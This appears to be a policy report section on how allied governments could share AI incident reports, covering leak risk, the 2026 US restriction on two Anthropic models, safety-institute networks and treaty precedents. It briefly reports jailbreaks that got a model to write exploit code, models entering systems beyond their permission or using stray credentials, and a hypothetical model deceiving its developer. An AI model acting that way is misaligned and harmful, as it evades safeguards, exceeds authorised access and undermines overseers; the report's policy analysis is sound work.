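The ranking reflects a small group's judgment, not measured results. Several authors work for Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' security, and they disclosed that some of the recommendations, such as testing specifications and auditing protocols, could expand its market. Information sharing was not among their examples, so the conflict of interest casts less doubt on its high ranking. RAND also had independent reviewers check whether commercial interests had influenced the recommendations.

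The agenda also asks governments to share classified information with AI developers. Cyber agencies have learned that companies contribute more willingly when they receive something useful in return. If GCHQ learned that a foreign group was trying to steal a model's weights, it could warn the developer through the NSA. The developer would then have a practical reason to answer GCHQ's questions about an incident.

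## Reasons to withhold a report, and what a recipient could do with it

A government may withhold an AI incident report even if it has permission to release it and a secure line to an ally. Its decision depends on what it could lose by sharing the report and whether the ally could do anything useful with it.

### What the sender could lose

Suppose US officials learn that a new American model sometimes breaks into systems it was told to leave alone. If they tell France, the French government might stop using the model, and the developer would lose sales over a fault it could perhaps have repaired in a week. Officials who want American companies to lead the market would be tempted to wait for the repair. Bad news can also cost a company more when it is about to go public, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted in July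 that two of the most powerful American technology companies were close to doing so.

The ally may have AI companies of its own. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, describes plans by BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and others to design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. A detailed American account of how a model gained a dangerous ability might help those companies build their own model.

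The sender may also fear that its report will reach an ally's regulator. The EU's AI Office can demand information and documents from developers and evaluate their models, and RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. Originator control would bar a French official from passing an American report to the AI Office, but the Americans would still have to trust French officials not to hint at what the office should ask next.

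A government may want to keep a dangerous capability for its own use. According to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use the company's Mythos model in cyber operations against adversaries. An agency that used a model this way would hesitate to circulate a description of how the model attacks, since a leak would help the targets defend themselves. The existing equities processes would not require the agency to justify withholding that description.

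A government might also withhold a report because of promises it made to the company that supplied it. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic committed to notify US officials of significant misuse and of serious jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards). It also offered them its threat intelligence before publication. These commitments are voluntary and do not mention allied governments. If the US government forwarded such a notice to the UK without asking, the company might disclose less in the next one. Getting the company's consent in advance would remove this reason to withhold reports. Anthropic may even want the UK to know, since it had already invited the UK AI Security Institute to test the safeguards on one of its models before launch.

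### What the sender could gain

Allies' computers hold American secrets, and American forces abroad depend on local power stations and hospitals. A warning that helps Britain protect its industrial control systems also protects some American interests. The benefit is largest when the two countries use the same equipment and the ally would not otherwise learn of the danger in time.

Sharing also brings reports in return, and Britain has useful ones to offer. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that two testers at the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, within a few hours of getting access. The jailbreak got the model to give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, the testers could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task. A US official who withholds a report about an American model risks hearing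 later, or in less detail, about the next weakness the British find in it.

An ally can also help check whether a finding is true. A second team may notice that the first team's test was badly designed, or that older models can do the same thing. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign AI institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

### How the risk of a leak grows with membership

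Every additional recipient is another place from which a report could leak. Suppose each recipient leaks with probability p, independently of the others. One recipient keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, so all n keep it with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The values of p in this table are illustrative, not measured.

| Chance that each recipient leaks | Britain alone | The four other Five Eyes members | The 31 other NATO members |
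|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% | 14% |
| 2% | 2% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 80% |

If p is 2%, a sender willing to accept a 10% risk could tell five allies but not six.

Independence is doubtful, however. NATO members read reports on shared networks, so one break-in or one spy at headquarters could expose every copy at once. If a shared server were the only danger and had a 2% chance of a break-in, the risk would be 2% no matter how many countries used it. If no two recipients leaked the same report, the risks would add up to 62% for NATO. So even if p were known to be exactly 2%, the risk of a leak from NATO could be anywhere from 2% to 62%. For the Five Eyes, the range is only 2% to 8%.

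The value of p may rise as more governments join. Investigators can find a leaker more easily when five governments have a document than when 32 do, so people in the larger group may be less careful. The value also depends on the country and on how many people there read the report.

The formula leaves out the risk that the secret leaks from the company first. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). A state that steals a model can find out for itself what the model can do. If there were already a 20% chance of such a theft, telling the other Five Eyes members at a p of 2% would add about six percentage points to the total risk, rather than eight.

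Leaks also differ in how much harm they do. News that a model had used stray credentials would embarrass the developer, but someone could use a leaked, working attack on industrial controllers to shut down power stations. A sender can reasonably tell many allies about the credentials while showing the attack to only one or two.

### The June 2026 restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government cut its allies off from two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a selected group of organizations that use it to find and repair software flaws.

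On the afternoon of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

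Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but an allied institute with the Amazon report could have checked it, since most of those models were already on sale. The US government had apparently acted on a report of a dangerous capability before anyone compared Fable with competing models.

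The order had no known exemption for allied governments or evaluators. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) says it covered nationals of allied countries, and Chatham House listed allied cyber defenders and foreign AI safety institutes among those affected. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) noted that Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan lost access despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. The EU had secured an offer of access to Mythos only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation.

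Britain's government spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they did not diversify (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*). European and American officials discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", but *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* (Chandler, 2026) found no commitment from Washington.

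The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day with an added safeguard. Foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had used the time to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune (2026)).

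The episode is weak evidence that Washington distrusts its allies' intelligence services. The order was based on nationality alone, so it treated a GCHQ analyst, a hostile hacker and an Anthropic engineer from Toronto alike. It also covered the use of models, which are far easier to abuse than reports about them. And the Five Eyes cyber agencies kept cooperating during the ban. Their heads published their joint warning about frontier models on 22 June, ten days into the ban, while four of the five countries had no access to two of the most capable models.

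But the episode shows that an intelligence alliance does not guarantee access to a model. The Commerce Department issued the order, the White House refused the British request, and decades of shared signals intelligence apparently made no difference. Any ally that plans to check American reports by testing American models has to allow for losing access to those models in an evening.

The order may also have made companies less willing to report. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its best public model because of a finding by another company's researchers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* suggested that American developers might become wary of showing their most capable models because they feared further government intervention. If an allied government responded to a report with a sweeping ban, companies would have the same reason to report less.

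### A narrower restriction in September

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, a week after the Five Country ministers had promised to work on timely access to frontier models. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that British officials were worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

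The White House was at least partly responsible. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the White House had followed this policy with every new frontier model.

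The request is a better guide than the June order to how Washington might treat an incident report, because it affected a trusted ally's official testers rather than foreigners in general. The official's reason also applies to a report. A government that has just learned how a model attacks power stations will want to protect its own before it tells anyone else. A two-day delay would do an ally little harm, but a six-week delay could leave its power stations exposed after criminals had obtained a similar model.

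By 11 October the administration had reversed the decision, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. American developers can now give the institute early access without defying the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). They do not have to, and no public commitment prevents the White House from making the same request about the next model.

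### What a recipient could do

An official in London who receives a report has several possible responses, and most of them do not require access to the model.

| Response | What the report must contain | Does the recipient need the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn operators | The equipment at risk and a useful precaution | No |
| Look for damage at home | Network addresses or other traces of the model's activity | No |
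| Restrict use of the model | Its name and version | No |
| Question the company | The developer's name, and permission to reveal what the recipient knows | No, though testing helps in judging the answers |
| Repeat the finding | The exact conditions and records of the original test | Yes |
| Check a repair | The original conditions and a description of the repair | Yes, ideally the versions from before and after |

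Warning operators is usually the least disruptive response and the easiest to reverse. If a report turns out to be wrong, a plant that disconnected a controller for a week has only been inconvenienced. Restricting a model can be far more disruptive, as it was in June. A government that cannot test the claim could start with narrower limits, such as denying the model access to passwords on official networks, and hold off on a full ban until someone has confirmed the finding.

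Questioning a company works only if the company has a reason to answer. The UK AI Security Institute depends on developers' goodwill to test models before release. The EU's AI Office can require answers by law, but a company that fears enforcement may answer narrowly.

Testers also need the right version of the model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so it is better for finding out what Anthropic's underlying model can do, but testers need Fable 5 to find out how well the public version's safeguards work. Fable 5 also changes over time. When it returned in July, its new safeguard blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and sent the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A British tester who received Amazon's report that month and tried the technique would nearly always have failed. The tester would have seen a notice that a safeguard had intervened, but would have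 needed the June version, which the public could no longer use, to check whether the original finding was correct.

Even if the recipient tests the right model, the results may not settle how dangerous the model is. RUSI points out that developers often use harmless tasks as stand-ins for real attacks, and that results depend heavily on the tools around the model. An allied team using different tools could, in good faith, get a different answer.

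### Countries with and without a developer or test institute

A country that hosts a frontier developer can question the developer's managers in person and may learn of incidents before any ally does. The United States also has testers at NIST and, as it demonstrated in June, the power to stop a company from serving foreigners. It would send most reports and depend on its allies mainly for confirmation and for news of what American models have done abroad.

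Britain has a strong institute. According to Stan, Bloomberg has called it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. It can replicate findings, make new ones and tell ministers when an American assessment looks wrong. Its weakness is that Washington can ask developers to withhold their models from it. Butcher lists Google DeepMind among the developers whose unreleased models the institute regained access to in October. If this is right, the institute can lose access even to the models of a London-based developer when an American company owns it.

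A small NATO country with neither an AI developer nor a strong institute can still warn its operators, search its networks and stop using the model. It cannot judge on its own whether the report is true, so a sentence confirming that British testers had reproduced the result would be more useful to it than a test method it could not run. If the model's weights are public, it could at least pay an outside laboratory to run a test.

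The sender could therefore limit leaks by giving the method only to allies that can test it, and giving everyone else the conclusion, the precautions and the names of those who confirmed the finding. If each country that received the method had a 2% chance of leaking it, the risk of a leak would be about 6% with three recipients, compared with 47% if all 31 received it. The smaller countries would have to accept being told less, but they would lose little they could use.

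They can also offer reports in return, because a model can misbehave on a computer in any country. Butcher reports that Britain planned to tighten the duty on operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. Even a country with no AI industry could pass a similar law and send the resulting reports to allies whose testers could investigate them. If the developer never noticed an incident, these reports might be the only record of it.

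### Why governments might need to track AI abroad

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives governments another reason to want reports from other countries. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments that later decide to restrain AI development will still be able to. The argument rests on the difference between training a model and running one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, which are hard to hide, but running it may take only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, so anyone can copy them onto a portable drive. Nobody yet knows how to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted.

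A government that hears of a catastrophically dangerous model only after it has been trained has therefore missed the best opportunity to contain it. Barnett concludes that governments should track dangerous capabilities early, at home and abroad. They would require their own developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and they would follow other countries' progress to judge the overall danger and notice when a rival is approaching a dangerous threshold. Barnett also proposes that governments, especially those of the United States and China, tell each other where major data centers are and what their unreleased models can do.

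Barnett is mainly concerned with rivals, whose companies an intelligence agency may have to spy on. Allies can ask one another for information, which takes fewer resources and does less damage if it becomes public. But they would have to ask for more than incident reports. Barnett is especially worried about models that can automate AI research, because they could help build more dangerous successors. Such a model might never break into a system or disobey anyone, so a cyber agency would have no intrusion to report.

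The case for restraint depends on the disputed premise that AI may become dangerous enough to stop. A government that rejects this premise would still have a reason to track AI abroad, because it would want to know if a foreign model could attack its hospitals. Measurement is a harder problem. Barnett concedes that nobody knows which capabilities would mark a point of no return, and that standard tests often miss important ones. Two allies could exchange complete and honest reports and still disagree about whether a model was dangerous. Britain could check an American assessment with its own tests, but a country without testers would have to choose which ally to believe.

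## Other routes between governments

A small country that cannot choose between two allies' assessments of a model would want a third opinion, but probably would not get one from an intelligence service. Most government testers work in AI security institutes, which have their own international network. Governments also discuss AI risks in the G7 and the OECD, and the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to warn each other of AI incidents.

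### The network of AI security institutes

The institutes founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

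A report sent through this network would reach Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which belong to neither the Five Eyes nor NATO. It would not reach New Zealand, a Five Eyes member, and only four of NATO's 32 members have their own seat in the network.

The network's new name describes its work accurately. In July 2026 it produced NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to testing language models automatically. Such a guide helps two institutes run comparable tests, but it does not give either one the other's results. Thurnherr notes that members promised at their first meeting to share results from their own evaluations, but only "as appropriate". They have announced no procedure for urgent alerts. According to NIST (2026), the US institute will use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests", which may not always include sharing bad news about American models.

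Some pairs of institutes have agreed to cooperate more closely. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an agreement to test models jointly, exchange staff, and share research and model access. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to share information on "emerging capabilities and risks", according to the law firm Hunton's *UK and Australia Announce Memorandum of Understanding on AI Security* (2026). That wording covers reports of dangerous capabilities, and testers in London could send one to Canberra without involving GCHQ.

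These agreements depend on political support. In September 2026, the White House delayed British tests of new models despite Britain's agreement with the American institute.

### What the British and American institutes should share

Thurnherr proposes a way for the two institutes to decide what to give the network. If sharing something would be useful, officials would ask whether it could be sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. They would share it if both answers were no and withhold it if either was yes. If an answer was unclear, they would decide case by case.

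| Decision | Information | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for testing and managing risk; testing software; definitions of an AI incident | Saves other institutes work and builds agreement; a leak would do little harm |
| Decide case by case | Early research; test results on released models; detailed test methods; risk estimates and forecasts | Helps others judge models, but could upset developers or help someone misuse a model |
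| Withhold from the network | Test results on unreleased models; access to those models; model weights and other trade secrets; detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier developers | A leak could help thieves, competitors or hostile states, and developers might stop cooperating |

Under these rules, the institutes would withhold the report on the unreleased model that can take over industrial control systems. They would also withhold the invented report of a model using stray credentials, at least until the developer released that model. The network would automatically receive almost no incident reports, although it would receive a definition of an AI incident.

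That may be too strict for misbehavior, which has no category of its own in the framework. A count of how often a model broke a rule is much less dangerous than a working attack, even if both come from pre-release tests. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and that some test results are far more sensitive than others. The framework also assumes that institutes rely on developers' goodwill. If governments gave institutes the power to demand information, upsetting a developer would matter less.

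Information too sensitive to share with ten members may still be suitable for one trusted ally. Thurnherr would leave that option open for everything in the bottom row, but does not specify a channel.

### The G7 and the OECD

The G7 members are the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. On 18 June 2026, during the American ban on foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that G7 leaders were working out a "trusted partners" scheme. The United States had made no known commitment to it.

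Such a scheme would mainly concern access to models, but it could also help with incident reports. Governments would have to agree on which countries to trust, what security to require and whom to call in each capital. A sender could use the same list of countries and contacts to distribute a warning, and the recipients would have access to the model they needed to check it. However, a country that lost its trusted status in a trade dispute might lose both the model and the warnings.

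The OECD's reporting framework has 29 criteria that let countries describe incidents in the same way while keeping their own laws on who must report and what happens next. If Japan and France both used it, an analyst could tell whether two incidents involved the same kind of system and harm. The OECD also defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so a shared record could include near misses even though they do not meet the OECD's definition of an incident.

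Classified reports could use the same fields as public ones with little extra effort. British officials could then compare an NSA warning with public cases without rewriting either. However, a common format cannot make anyone send a report or protect its contents.

### Warning China

China develops frontier models but belongs to none of these groups. The Five Eyes and NATO exclude it by design, so their members have had to learn about its models on their own.

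In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Days later, after President Trump met President Xi at the White House, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) called it AI.

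Two months later, the details were still missing. Bessent said on 10 November that the countries also expected to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing public on who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, identified a dispute behind the delay, in which neither side wants the other to decide alone what counts as a serious threat to national security.

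When the presidents met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent instead announced in an interview that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them.

An incident from the spring shows why both countries might want a channel anyway. Huxiu recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air to support a boarding when a senior analyst reread the assessment and stopped the operation. Neither government has linked the case to the channel, and the commentary infers a connection from the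 dates. Humans had ordered the operation, so requiring human involvement would not have been enough.

A channel could also stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. OpenAI has said that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models entered nonpublic parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reports. Australia is an American ally and could reasonably accept OpenAI's account. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a technical event could look like an attack.

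A phone call might not persuade Chinese officials, because a spy agency that had been caught could give the same excuse. Beijing would want the developer's records of the test, and Washington might refuse to hand them over. Even so, an early call that identified the computers involved and confirmed that the test had stopped would give the officials something to check.

Experts interviewed in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses, such as those in cybersecurity. Flaws in software that both countries use would be a sensible first test of a US-China channel. The United States is much less likely to tell China how an unreleased American model attacks power stations, so the channel cannot replace an allied one. Using it might also require an ally's permission, since under originator control the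 United States would have to ask Britain before passing a British finding to China.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Members | Secrecy | Skill in testing AI | Speed | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes and NATO intelligence channels | Five or 32 countries | Up to Top Secret | Strong on hacking and codes; unclear on model behavior | Minutes to send, but often days to approve | Cyber agencies can warn operators |
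| NAAIMES | Nine countries and the EU | Suited to material that could become public | Strong in several members | No announced alert procedure | Mostly advisory |
| Agreements between two institutes | Two countries | Whatever both can protect | Strong | Potentially the same day | Can test models and advise ministers |
| G7 "trusted partners" | Seven countries, if they agree | Undecided | Depends on each country's institute | Undecided | Leaders can give orders to their own agencies |
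| OECD framework | Mostly rich countries | Suited to public records | Provides a format, not testers | Not designed for alerts | None |
| US–China channel | Two rivals | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Prompt, according to Bessent | Either government can restrain its own developers and forces |

An agreement between two institutes is the best of these routes for reporting a rare misbehavior that takes hundreds of test runs to confirm. Intelligence channels are better for reports of a working attack or a foreign group. None of the six routes has a published rule that requires one government to tell another about an AI incident.

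### Two treaties that require early warning

Governments have accepted such a duty for disease and nuclear accidents. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which governments revised in 2005 after the SARS outbreak, bind nearly every country. Four diseases, including smallpox, always require notice. For most other events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
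- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making its assessment, even if no one abroad has fallen ill. Gomez and colleagues borrowed the smallpox rule for their list of AI incidents that should escalate at once. The four questions could suit less clear cases. For example, a model that broke out of a test network would be unusual and might well be able to reach computers abroad.

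Compliance has been uneven. On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a local health authority's public notice and other open sources, and had to ask China for details. The regulations give a government 24 hours to send a first reply to such a request, but China provided information on 3 January, two days after the WHO asked. The regulations carry no penalty for a late reply, but they allow the WHO to act on unofficial reports, so it could question China without waiting for China to report the cluster.

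South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, soon after its scientists identified it, as the rules intend. Within days Britain, the United States and many other countries restricted travel from southern Africa, and the South African government complained that these countries were punishing it for good science. Anthropic had a similar experience in June 2026, when a report about one of its models led to an 18-day ban. A duty to notify works better if recipients also promise to respond proportionately.

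The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The Soviet Union had said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention that September, and it took effect a month later.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or probably will, and the release could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The government must then notify the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then promptly send any information that would help those countries protect themselves. Each country names a contact whom others can reach at any hour.

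Serious accidents are rare, so there is little evidence of how well countries comply. Japan informed the agency about Fukushima on the day the emergency began in 2011. In 2017, monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. Russia could also have argued that the convention did not apply, because the amounts reaching Europe were harmless. The state where an accident happens judges whether it could matter to other countries, and that state has an interest in deciding that it could not.

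Other countries could detect the ruthenium, and they may detect an outbreak when infected travelers end up in their hospitals. But if a model deceives its developer inside a company's laboratory, nothing crosses a border for other governments to detect, so they would not know that a notice was missing. An AI treaty would therefore depend more heavily on honest reporting, or on inspectors with access to the developers.

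An AI treaty would also need domestic laws that require developers to report incidents. A health ministry can notify the WHO because doctors and laboratories report to the ministry. Nuclear operators also report to their regulators. The United States has no federal law requiring AI developers to report incidents, so it could sign a treaty and have no reports to share.

The nuclear convention lets recipients use the information they receive without restriction unless the notifying country provides it in confidence, whereas originator control requires them to ask the originator first. Without needing a treaty, allies could apply the convention's rule to a model's version, its behavior and the recommended precautions, and keep originator control for the rest.

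### The case for two tracks

Allies could also send different parts of a report by different routes. The institutes would exchange technical findings, including the model's version, the test conditions, the number of runs and any precautions. Intelligence channels would carry working attacks, weaknesses that victims haven't yet fixed and anything obtained by spying. Thurnherr makes a similar distinction between what the whole network should receive and what only trusted allies should. The Hoover Institution has also published a proposal for overlapping circles of international cooperation on frontier AI.

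For the model that can take over industrial control systems, the institute at NIST would tell its British counterpart which model it was, what kind of equipment was at risk and how often the attack had worked. The two institutes would keep this exchange private because the model is unreleased. The NSA would send GCHQ the attack itself. British testers could start planning their own experiment on the first day, while GCHQ worked out which plants to warn.

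A report of stray credentials could go entirely through the institutes, avoiding the American rules on releasing intelligence. Japan, South Korea and Singapore could receive the same findings once the model was on sale.

In the encryption case of December 2026, Britain is not known to have received the facts about the models. A second track could have carried those facts without revealing the mathematics.

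Two tracks would also give allies a backup. When the US government restricted British testers' access to new models in September, the intelligence relationship remained in place. If a leak made the NSA cautious about sharing information, the institutes could still exchange what was safe to disclose.

### Duplication, delay and spreading secrecy

With two channels, two sets of staff must handle the same incident, and the institutes are short of people. The more serious danger is that British officials will count one event twice. If GCHQ and the UK AI Security Institute each receive an American account of the same test, a minister may think that two sources have confirmed the result. Both reports should therefore carry the same reference number and identify the original test. Some duplication in testing is still useful. Thurnherr warns that institutes that share everything may come to rely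 on the same methods and repeat the same mistakes, so a British team should still run its own test.

Splitting a report also takes time, because somebody has to decide which sentences go where. If the NSA must review the whole text first, the institute's half will be as slow as the classified half. The company could avoid this delay by writing two parts from the start and sending each to the right office. The federal guidance of October 2026 already gives companies a way to report to NIST, the NSA and CISA, so sending the parts separately would need no new office. If the danger is urgent, the institute could send the model's name and a precaution immediately and the rest later.

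It is harder to keep secrecy from spreading to the institute's findings. The institute at NIST belongs to the US government, so officials could classify its findings if they met the other conditions of the 2009 order. Once the NSA had a classified file on an incident, a cautious official might classify the institute's version too, in case a reader could work out the file's contents from it. Like a developer that had worked with the NSA, testers who had read both versions might find it safest to discuss neither.

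The institutes could limit this by keeping some testers away from the classified file, so those testers could publish without fear of revealing it. The two governments could also agree that findings already shared between institutes stay unclassified unless a named official gives written reasons for restricting them. Neither measure would bind a White House that wanted the whole subject kept secret. Developers could still publish results from their own tests, as Anthropic did in October, and allied testers could work from those.
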